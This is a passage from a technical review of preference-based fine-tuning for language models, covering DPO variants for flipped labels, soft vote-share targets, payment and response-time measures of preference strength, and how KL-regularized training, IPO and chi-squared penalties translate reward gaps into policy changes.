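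*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts labels into correct, flipped and tied ones by comparing the policy's implicit reward gap between the recorded winner and loser with a running average of that gap. Because the comparison is with the average, a label can be treated as suspect even when the policy's implicit reward is higher for the recorded winner. Each pair gets a mixture of three losses, which widen the gap, reverse it or push it towards zero. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method's average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

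Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted DPO gives each label its own weight w between 0 and 1. The predicted probability of the recorded choice becomes

wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(−d),

where d is the gap in favor of the recorded winner. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = 0.5 the label has no effect, and at w = 0 it counts as a vote for the other response. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough.

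They also prove a limit on any such method. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the chance of misjudging whether it was flipped is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when we know the true reward gap d. This bound equals the minority's share of the votes, which is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 40% for a gap of 0.41. Finding every flipped label requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, the required gap is about 9.9, or a win rate of 99.995%. It is therefore hardest to tell whether a single label is a mistake when the pair is contested.

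For a test on a language model, they flipped up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A reward model then compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. Conservative and robust DPO received the true flip rate. The win rates were:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
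| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO again does worse than no correction, as the double smoothing would suggest. Robust DPO also does worse, even when given the exact flip rate. One possible reason, from Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, is that with 30% of labels flipped, their loss needs about six times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels.

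The two methods that correct individual labels perform well, but probably not because they identify the flipped ones. Reliability weighting reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it down-weighted were correct. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs, yet its win rates were about the same. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. They may work mainly by limiting what the policy learns from pairs that are hard to fit, which would include contested ones.

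### Vote shares as targets

When several people have judged a pair, developers can train directly on v, the share of them who chose A. The soft-label loss is the average of the plain loss over their votes, so it is lowest when the reward gap equals the log-odds of v, which is 0.85 for seven votes out of ten. Soft labels therefore deliberately make the reward gap reflect how much people agree. Small panels give only rough estimates of the share, but the errors average out, whereas majority labels exaggerate agreement.

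*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators disagree systematically, the correct target is the distribution of their labels, which a single label approximates poorly. Training on soft labels brings predictions closer to the annotators' votes. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), the KL divergence from those votes was 0.36 after training on soft labels and 0.57 after training on majority votes.

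Models trained on soft labels can still be poor at identifying where people disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested such models on Arabic comments that annotators had checked for sexism. The models ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones, and their AUROC for detecting disagreement was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-frequency method. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that training on all the votes shrank reward gaps on both agreed and contested pairs.

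#### Geometric averaging

A policy can also fit soft labels well and still write worse responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares the soft-label loss, which it calls conservative DPO because 1 − v takes the place of ε for each pair, with a new loss. The new loss replaces the winner's probability with π(A|x)^v · π(B|x)^(1−v), a weighted geometric average, and uses the reversed weights for the loser. After the exponents combine, what remains is

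−log σ((2v − 1)d).

An even split makes the factor 2v − 1 zero, so the pair has no effect. At v = 0.9 the factor is 0.8. When d is zero, the gradient has the same size as under the soft-label loss, v − 0.5, but the two losses differ as the gap grows. At v = 0.7 and a gap of 2.20, the soft-label loss shrinks the gap towards 0.85, while the geometric loss still widens it. Agreement therefore affects how strongly a pair changes the policy, but it no longer sets a finite gap at which the pair stops having an effect.

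The experiments trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. In existing datasets most soft labels were above 0.95, so the experimenters built new pairs with more modest labels, including three sets based on everyday plans such as a trip to the cinema. The win rates against GPT-4's answers were:

| Training data | DPO | Soft-label loss | Geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
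| Plans, labels of 0.8 and above removed | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plans, more labels at low confidence | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |
| Helpful dialogue | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |

The soft-label loss did much worse than DPO on the plans, where modestly confident labels were common. Yet it was the best of the three at predicting which response the judge would prefer. DPO predicted this correctly for 94% of familiar kinds of pairs, but for 62% of pairs that included GPT-4's answers.

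The paper's explanation is a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. Modest labels produce modest reward gaps, so the policy stays close to the reference policy and may keep giving a common but mediocre answer. This is reasonable, but it concerns the policy's training more than the labels, since a smaller KL penalty β would also let the policy move further for the same gap. Larger gaps helped in these experiments, but that doesn't show that the soft-label loss misrepresented the votes.

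The soft labels also came from the probabilities that a larger PaLM 2 model assigned to each choice, rather than from human votes. A label of 0.7 measures that model's confidence, which may not match the share of people who would make the same choice. The same model judged the final answers.

#### Extra caution about close votes

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, start from a soft label and assume that it may be somewhat wrong. Their loss, DPO-PRO, moves the vote share v by up to √(ρv(1 − v)) against the policy's current preference, where ρ sets the amount of caution. With ρ = 0.1, the resting gap falls from 2.20 to 1.42 for a 90% share, and from 0.85 to 0.22 for a 70% share. A majority below about 65% gets no gap. Compared with label smoothing, DPO-PRO reduces the gap much more for close votes and less when people nearly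 all agree.

The results are mixed. On a public dataset, the method with ρ = 0.1 had a win rate of 40% without added noise, compared with 44% for DPO. With 30% noise, it had 34% and DPO had 36%. It beat DPO only with 60% noise, by one point. At that level most recorded preferences are wrong, so learning less from them helps.

DPO-PRO did better on a task where the model designs rules for choosing which mothers receive calls from a health program. The soft labels came from an AI judge that compared each training pair ten times. Without added noise, the rules from the most cautious version of DPO-PRO scored 5,797 under human-designed reward functions, against 5,465 for DPO. The judge's win rates barely differed, at 15.7% and 15.4%.

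#### When agreement belongs in the gap

A gap based on vote share is appropriate if the reward model is meant to predict how people will vote. It also makes sense for matters of taste, such as tone or formatting, if people care roughly the same amount and each person's opinion should count once. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that soft labels can preserve valid disagreement that a single hard label would lose. If a vote is close because two responses are about equally good, a small gap rightly gives the policy little incentive to shift toward the preferred one.

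Vote shares are a bad target when people split because the judgement is hard. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the response with the correct drug dose and the rest miss the error in the other response, while 99% reject a response with a typo. Soft labels give the correct dose a reward gap of 0.41 and the correct spelling a gap of 4.60, about eleven times as large. Majority labels from a large panel would at least count both as wins.

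## Measuring preference strength apart from the vote

Any training target calculated from votes can give a typo more weight than a wrong drug dose. Developers can instead ask annotators how much an improvement is worth to them, or infer preference strength from other data, such as how quickly they choose.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a question from economics, asking annotators to rank the better response first and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dialogue dataset. They reported that naming a price made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer.

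The training method, cardinal DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. If an annotator would pay w to get A instead of B, and d is the implicit reward gap, the loss is

(d − w)².

For a single judgement, the gap stops growing at w, whereas the plain loss would keep widening it. If several people price the same pair, the loss is lowest when the gap equals their average payment, counting payments for B as negative. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a strong minority, the plain loss favors A, but accurate payments would give B a lead of 0.9, which matches the average preference.

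Whitfill and Slocum prove that if payments cover every pair of responses to every prompt, training on the resulting rewards always finds the feasible model the developer most prefers, which no algorithm can always do from choices alone, even error-free ones. The proof assumes that the payments are exact and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying.

The valuations look sensible. For a prompt about common data structures, the losing response consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the annotator valued the difference at 6.34. The difference between two acceptable definitions of "nuclear family", one more formal and informative, was valued at 0.13. But votes would probably also show a larger gap for the first pair, since hardly anyone would choose the error message.

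In a second check, a model trained with cardinal DPO predicted payments on new pairs with 56% lower squared error than one trained with ordinary DPO. The payments therefore contain a signal that ordinary DPO doesn't fully recover. However, squared error also penalizes gaps on the wrong scale. If the true strengths are 1, 2 and 3, a model with gaps of 3, 6 and 9 has the proportions exactly right, but its mean squared error is 18.7, compared with 4.7 for a model whose gaps are all zero. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to have the same spread as Bradley-Terry rewards, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

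They also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This doesn't follow, because the logistic assumption concerns the noise in judgements of a single pair and is compatible with any distribution of quality gaps across pairs.

### Three tests of training on payments

The first experiment used two models that gave different answers to only three prompts. Annotators chose and priced the better answer to each prompt, and said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the first model's weight in a mixture of the two. In this setting, DPO favors the model that wins more prompts, while cardinal DPO favors the one with the larger total payment. If a model wins one prompt by 5 and loses the other two by 1 each, only cardinal DPO favors it.

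Cardinal DPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 44 times and DPO 16 times. These numbers add up to more than 48 because both methods count as right when the annotator is indifferent, which presumably happened 12 times. Without those cases, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that people weigh improvements by something like the amounts they state, instead of counting wins, though Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

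In the second experiment, the preference labels came from a reward model fine-tuned on the payments. Cardinal DPO used the exact difference between two responses' scores, while DPO used only which response scored higher. Mistral-7B, an open language model, earned a 50% higher average reward when trained with cardinal DPO than with DPO. Cardinal DPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large score differences and nearly absent on close ones. These conditions were close to a best case for cardinal DPO, because the labels had no noise and the same reward model was used to score the results. The experiment shows what accurate strength labels could achieve, but it did not test whether people can provide them.

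The third experiment trained the same model on the real payments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference in a held-out set and sorted the differences into substance and style. The first five rows show how often each trained model favored the response that the annotator preferred:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
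| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that DPO wastes training on style because it weights every comparison equally, and that payments shift training toward improvements that matter. The table fits that explanation, but the evidence is thin. They report no error bars or sample sizes for these figures. The two style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, which suggests a small sample. If there were only nine style pairs, the figures would differ by a single pair. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the improvement is about ten extra wins.

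Both models also do worse than chance on differences of substance, so cardinal DPO has hardly learned to recognize a better answer. The scores vary widely with the KL penalty β. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO favored the preferred response in 65.0% of all pairs and DPO in 50.0%, but at β = 0.25 both fell to 34.0%. Whitfill and Slocum describe the results as robust because cardinal DPO is ahead or level at every setting. The direction of the benefit is robust in that sense, but we can infer little about its size from such unstable scores.

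Part of the benefit might also come from the squared loss, which gives every pair a finite target, rather than from the payments. Training with the same loss and a payment of 1 for every pair would test this, but the experiments compare cardinal DPO only with ordinary DPO. The two methods scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning. On MMLU exam questions, for example, cardinal DPO scored 56.4% and DPO scored 56.7%.

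### Objections to payments

The payments were hypothetical, so annotators may have exaggerated them. Whitfill and Slocum reply that experiments in economics often find no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. They also divide each annotator's payments by that annotator's standard deviation, so exaggerating every payment by the same factor would do no harm. The method would not correct for uneven exaggeration, which could happen if people named a high price for medical accuracy because it seems the responsible answer, and a more honest price for a joke.

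Dividing by the standard deviation also corrects for differences in wealth. An annotator who would pay ten times as much as a colleague for every improvement ends up with the same influence. But if she would pay more because she cares ten times as much, the correction removes a real difference. Whitfill and Slocum set this problem aside by treating the goal as one developer's preference rather than a compromise between people. But their data come from five hired annotators, who each valued different pairs. The dataset also mixes judgements in money with judgements made relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

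A payment also reflects only what the annotator notices and what the answer is worth to her. If she misses a wrong drug dose, she will pay nothing to correct it. If she notices it but will never take the drug, she may pay little. Payments can therefore distinguish a typo from a medical error when annotators recognize both, but they can't replace the expertise needed to recognize them.

Developers have long avoided numerical judgements for fear that they are noisier than choices. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) compares the two under standard noise models and finds that the better method depends on how noisy each judgement is, not on the number of items or judgements. Numerical scores are better if their noise is low enough. But the analysis assumes that choices become more consistent as the quality gap grows, and at the same rate for every pair. If that rate varies, collecting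 more choices won't remove the resulting error, so even noisy payments could be worth collecting.

A more basic objection is that people may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up an answer on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These annotators' inconsistency was biased in one direction, so collecting more judgements wouldn't cancel it out. Neither of the paper's two datasets included payments, but asking people for a price seems at least as likely to produce invented answers as asking them for a choice.

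No later study seems to have repeated the payment experiments. The follow-up with the most similar method is *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which also fits rewards to numerical differences by squared error, then combines them with ordinary comparisons. Because it uses ratings, it doesn't test whether people can put a price on an answer.

### What response times add

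Developers can record how long a choice takes without asking annotators anything extra. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with a drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up noisily over time, at an average rate set by the quality gap Δu, until it reaches a boundary at a for response A or −a for response B. The person then chooses. A's win rate is σ(2aΔu), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a choice sharpness κ of 2a, and the average time is

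a · tanh(aΔu) / Δu.

Response times help most when votes are nearly unanimous. With a = 1, the average time falls from 0.43 to 0.22 as the win rate rises from 99% to 99.99%. A halved time is far easier to detect than one fewer dissenter per hundred. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves for linear reward models that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and much more slowly when times are included. It also designs a loss in which small errors in predicting response times have little effect on the rewards. Training with this loss recovered rewards more accurately than using choices alone in a test on pairs of images, but an existing scoring model generated both the choices and the times.

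Response times can also separate quality from choice sharpness. In the earlier example, a slight but obvious improvement (Δu = 0.5) and a large but hard-to-see one (Δu = 5) had the same win rate. In the drift-diffusion model, the annotator judging the slight improvement is more cautious and takes 3.5 units of time on average, compared with 0.035 for the large one.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) extends this to anonymous annotators who disagree. It proves that choices and response times together are enough to recover the population's average preference, even if each person makes only one choice. Fast choices indicate strong preferences, so a minority with a strong preference can outweigh a majority with a mild one. In real data from 98 people choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, the estimate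 had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average of individually estimated preferences, compared with about 0.993 for choices alone. The improvement is consistent but small, and the task is much simpler than comparing essays.

These results assume that all annotators are equally cautious. If they are not, someone who double-checks every answer would appear to have weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. Sawarni and colleagues add that the time needed to take in the options before weighing them may depend on the text.

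The model also assumes equally noisy evidence for every pair, which is a more serious problem for this use. If the noise can vary, choices and response times reveal the quality gap only relative to the noise. An annotator spots a typo in a second but may need minutes to check a drug dose. Under the model, the quick choice would count as the stronger preference, so relying on response times can lead to the same mistake as relying on votes.

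### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, relies on much weaker assumptions because it uses only the order of the strength signals within each group of comparisons. If each group contains only one annotator's comparisons, sorted from fastest to slowest, the method never ranks a slow annotator's choices against a fast colleague's.

Each comparison in the group gets a score s, the reward gap in favor of the response the annotator chose. An anchor with a fixed score of 0 goes at the bottom of the ranking. Training makes the whole ranking as probable as possible by treating it as a series of draws, in which each remaining item's chance of coming next is proportional to e^s. For two comparisons, with the stronger preference first, the loss is

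−log[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] − log[e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor's e⁰. Gaps of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.72. If the ranking put the second preference first, the same gaps would give a loss of 1.53. The anchor pushes every gap above zero, so the model still learns which response won. For a group with one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix in pairs that have no strength signal.

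Because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, Kaufmann and colleagues also introduce the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation, across random pairs of items, between the absolute true difference in value and the absolute predicted difference. A score of 1 means the predicted sizes follow the true ones exactly, up to scale, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. The model in the earlier example, with gaps of 3, 6 and 9 for true strengths of 1, 2 and 3, would score 1. Computing the correlation exactly requires the true values, so it works best in simulations.

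In simulations with 50 training comparisons and annotators of different speeds, ResponseRank raised this correlation from 0.53 to 0.67 when annotators always chose the better item, and from 0.50 to 0.56 when a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times. Putting all annotators into one group lowered it to 0.42 in the first case, well below the plain loss. In four simulated control tasks, policies trained on ResponseRank's rewards mostly did better than those trained on Bradley-Terry rewards, but each setting had only five runs and many differences fell within the margin of error.

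The plain loss scored 0.53 even though the win rates in that test contained no information about preference strength. The simulated annotators never made a mistake, so every win rate was 0 or 1. The model must have learned preference strength from having to give each item one consistent score and similar items similar scores, an explanation that Kaufmann and colleagues also give. A reward gap can therefore reflect quality even when win rates don't. But the simulation compared any item with any other, while language datasets compare only responses to the same prompt, which makes it harder to learn whether an improvement to a poem is larger than an improvement to a piece of code.

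### Agreement as a measure of strength

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, the dataset with four judgements per pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model 30 times with each strength signal, using one randomly drawn judgement per pair as the label. Scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, were:

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
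| Annotator agreement | 55.6% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Ordering by response time was no better than a random order. One likely reason is that the recorded time includes the time MultiPref's annotators spent rating several qualities and justifying their answers. For a typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with response length and only −0.08 with agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement as a stand-in for true strength, so the second correlation can't show whether time measures something that agreement misses. The benchmark score is better evidence that response time doesn't help.

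The gain of 0.6 points from stated strength could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). MultiPref offers only "slight" and "clear" preferences, and a third of the comparisons had no counterpart with the other strength to be ranked against. Stated strength may still contain useful information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better. This fits the idea that people choose more reliably when they care more, though the sample is too small to be sure. People may also say "much better" when they are confident, even if little is at stake.

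Agreement gained 3.0 points and matched the plain loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. One possible explanation is that people agree more when one response is much better, which would make agreement a good proxy for quality. But RewardBench 2, like RewardBench, scores models against accepted answers, so emphasizing uncontroversial pairs could raise the score by itself. The gains were mainly in safety, mathematics and a category called Ties, in which several answers are equally correct. Correct mathematics is valuable and easy for competent judges to agree on, so we can't determine from the benchmark which explanation is right.

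The agreement score is also closer to an average of stated preference strengths than to a count of votes. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, with opposing votes subtracted and the total divided by four. Four slight preferences for A give 0.5, the same as three clear preferences for A and one for B. Averaging four people's statements removes much of the noise in one person's. Changing the weight of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference, but Kaufmann and colleagues didn't try a weight of 1, which would have tested agreement alone.

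The score also draws on four judgements per pair, while the plain loss used one. Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because using the same scores as soft labels gained only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The ranking loss seems to make better use of the scores. It requires only that pairs with higher agreement scores have larger gaps, so the scores don't have to be correct probabilities.

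To find out whether agreement works because it tracks quality, we would need pairs where annotators agree about a minor difference, such as an obvious typo, and pairs where they disagree about an important one, such as a medical error that only some of them notice. Whitfill and Slocum's data includes payments but only one annotator for each training pair, while MultiPref has four annotators per pair but no payments.

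## What KL-regularized optimization does with a large gap

A reward gap has the same effect on the policy's training whether the gap reflects quality, agreement or an accident of the data. A short calculation shows how far a gap of a given size moves the policy.

### From a reward gap to odds

For a single prompt, the training objective introduced earlier is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

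where the sums run over all possible responses y. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise this total, so its derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every response. That derivative is r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

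π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

If the reward gap is the log-odds of the win rate p, training multiplies the odds of A over B by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). Some values of this factor:

| Win rate p | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
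|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained policy gives A exactly as often as annotators choose it. A smaller β exaggerates the majority. When β is 0.1 and annotators choose A 60% of the time, the policy gives A 98% of the time.

Agreement matters even more when the better response is rare. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives a better answer once in a million attempts and a standard one otherwise. If 70% of annotators prefer the better answer, the trained policy gives it about once in 200 attempts. If 90% prefer it, the policy gives it 99.97% of the time. How much better the answer is affects these rates only by changing how many annotators prefer it. The two answers are equally likely when the reward gap is β log(1,000,000),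 or 1.38, which corresponds to a win rate of about 80%.

### How one β divides the divergence

The unit of KL divergence is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Take two prompts for which the reference policy splits evenly between two responses, and let β be 1. On the first, one response corrects a typo in the other, and 99% of annotators choose the correction. The second asks about end-of-life care, and 60% choose A. On the first prompt, the policy moves from 50% to 99%, which uses

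0.99 log(0.99 / 0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01 / 0.5) = 0.637 nats.

On the second, it moves from 50% to 60%, a divergence of 0.020 nats. The trivial fix therefore uses about 32 times as much divergence as the important but contested change.

To estimate how much value this loses, suppose the correction is worth 0.2 to everyone, while A is worth 30 to the 60% who choose it and −20 to everyone else, for an average of 10. Training then adds 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.1, to the average annotator's expected value. Swapping the two movements would add 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 10, or about 4.9, for the same total divergence. This comparison assumes the goal is average benefit, which is debatable for questions like the second.

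With a fixed β, the ideal policy for each prompt depends only on that prompt's rewards, so removing the typo from the dataset would leave A at 60%. But developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, and then one prompt can affect another. The divergence averages 0.33 nats across the two prompts. If every prompt resembled the second, a developer targeting that average could lower β to 0.2, and A's share would reach 88%. Easy agreements elsewhere in the data therefore keep β higher and A's share lower.

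### Which distortions β can correct

β absorbs a constant choice sharpness κ. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that the coefficient in the DPO loss is the weight on the KL divergence divided by the scale of annotators' noise.

This holds for the ideal solution, but the coefficient also scales the gradient. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. Lowering the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, as expected with a weaker penalty. But at the smallest values, the gradients were so weak that the policy stayed close to the reference. The usual optimizer, AdamW, partly hides this effect. Common settings such as 0.05 are also well above these values.

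Stretching or squeezing the rewards within one prompt is also harmless if it preserves their order and only the top response matters. The response with the highest reward stays the same, and the policy converges on it as β approaches zero. At an ordinary β, though, the distortion changes how often the policy gives each response.

If κ or the level of agreement differs between prompts, no single β can correct for it, because lowering β enlarges every change. A separate β for each prompt would help if κ were constant within the prompt and known, but no one can infer it from the votes. Differences between pairs can even reverse the order of responses to one prompt. In the earlier example, 99% of annotators reject a typo, but only 60% choose the right drug dose. If the two rewards add up, an answer with the wrong dose and no typo gets a reward 4.19 higher (4.60 − 0.41) than one with the right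 dose and a typo. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong dose by 66.

### When the vote is unanimous

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL penalty stops working when everyone prefers the same response. A win rate of 1 has infinite log-odds, so the reward gap is infinite, while the penalty for dropping a response is finite. The best policy therefore never gives the losing response, however large β is. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, for example, a policy that never gives B has a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

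Every pair with a single label looks unanimous, though true unanimity may be uncommon. Even with three labels, a pair whose true win rate is 0.8 will look unanimous 52% of the time. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO on such data increases the odds of each chosen response over its rejected partner without limit, provided that no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. β affects only how quickly the odds grow.

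The chosen response can become much less likely while the DPO loss falls, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, each measured relative to the reference. Suppose β is 0.1 and training cuts the chosen response to a thousandth of its reference probability and the rejected one to 10⁻³⁰ of its own. The implicit reward gap is then 0.1 × log 10²⁷, or 6.2, and the loss is close to zero. If this happens to every pair, nearly all of the policy's probability has moved to responses that no annotator compared.

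Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model is safer than DPO because the reward model underfits. Its reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. This difference is easy to overstate, since a DPO policy also shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, and developers stop training long before any gap becomes infinite.

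But the stopping point then depends partly on arbitrary details of the training setup. Kruzhilov treats training on a pair as finished once the gradient with respect to the log-ratio between the responses falls below some tolerance t. For a single label, that happens at a reward gap of log(β/t − 1). He estimates t at about 0.0006 in his experiments. With β = 0.1, the same tolerance would stop every single-label pair at a gap of about 5.1, a predicted win rate of 99.4%, regardless of how people would split between the responses. Label smoothing at least replaces this with a limit that the developer chooses.

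### IPO's bounded gap

Azar and colleagues' own remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses win rates as rewards instead of their log-odds. A response's reward is its average win rate against responses drawn from the same source as the comparisons. If that source produces A and B equally often, A faces a copy of itself half the time, with a win rate of ½, and faces B the other half. The rewards are

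A: ½ · ½ + ½ · p

B: ½ · ½ + ½ · (1 − p).

The reward gap is p − ½, so training shifts the log-odds of A over B by (p − ½)/β. For a unanimous pair the shift is 0.5/β, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference.

As with DPO, developers can train on comparisons directly. Writing h for the shift in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, the loss for each label is

(h − 1/(2β))².

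Measured in A's favor, each vote for B has a target of −1/(2β), so the average target is p/(2β) − (1 − p)/(2β), which again equals (p − ½)/β.

The levels of the two kinds of gap aren't comparable, because each method needs its own β. The useful comparison is how fast each gap grows with agreement:

| Win rate p | Log-odds gap | Relative to p = 0.6 | IPO gap | Relative to p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
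| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5.4 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.3 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 22.7 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 5 |

IPO limits the influence of agreement, but it still measures agreement. Suppose a developer sets IPO's β so that the policy again corrects the typo 99% of the time. The probability of the answer about end-of-life care then rises from 50% to 72% instead of 60%, which uses 0.099 nats of KL divergence instead of 0.020. This is an improvement, but correcting the typo still uses more than six times as much.

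IPO's loss is, up to a constant factor, Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal DPO loss with a payment of ½ for every pair. IPO could therefore serve as the control that their payment experiments lacked.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses. With three responses in a clear order, DPO learned to always give the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. Another example is less convincing. The fourth of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. They report that with a small β, IPO picks the fourth response and DPO picks the first, which they attribute to the 99% win rate. But if every pair appears equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, exactly as IPO does. An exact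 DPO solution would therefore also pick the fourth response, so the difference must come from something else in the experiment.

Fisch and colleagues identify a problem with giving every recorded win the same target. If the data contain only A beating B and B beating C, IPO puts A ahead of C by twice the target. Adding a comparison in which A beats C should increase confidence in A, but it reduces that lead to 1.33 times the target.

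Researchers still use IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes an IPO variant because DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term.

### How weak the penalty is in practice

A large gap can also be a mistake by the reward model, and an exponential policy responds to mistakes as strongly as to real improvements. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is therefore too weak a penalty. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, so making a response a thousand times likelier counts as 6.9. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds a penalty that uses the ratio itself, which here is 1,000. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips very large gaps.

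The change limits how much more likely any response can become. If rewards span a range R, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. With R = 4.60 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 47 instead of 10²⁰.

In one of their examples, the reference policy gives a decent response half the time and a bad one 5% of the time. The bad response never appears in the comparisons, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 1, compared with 0.5 for the decent response and 0 for all others. With β at 0.1, the KL-regularized policy gives the bad response 94% of the time. The combined penalty reduces this to about 26%.

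Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline, with these win rates:

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
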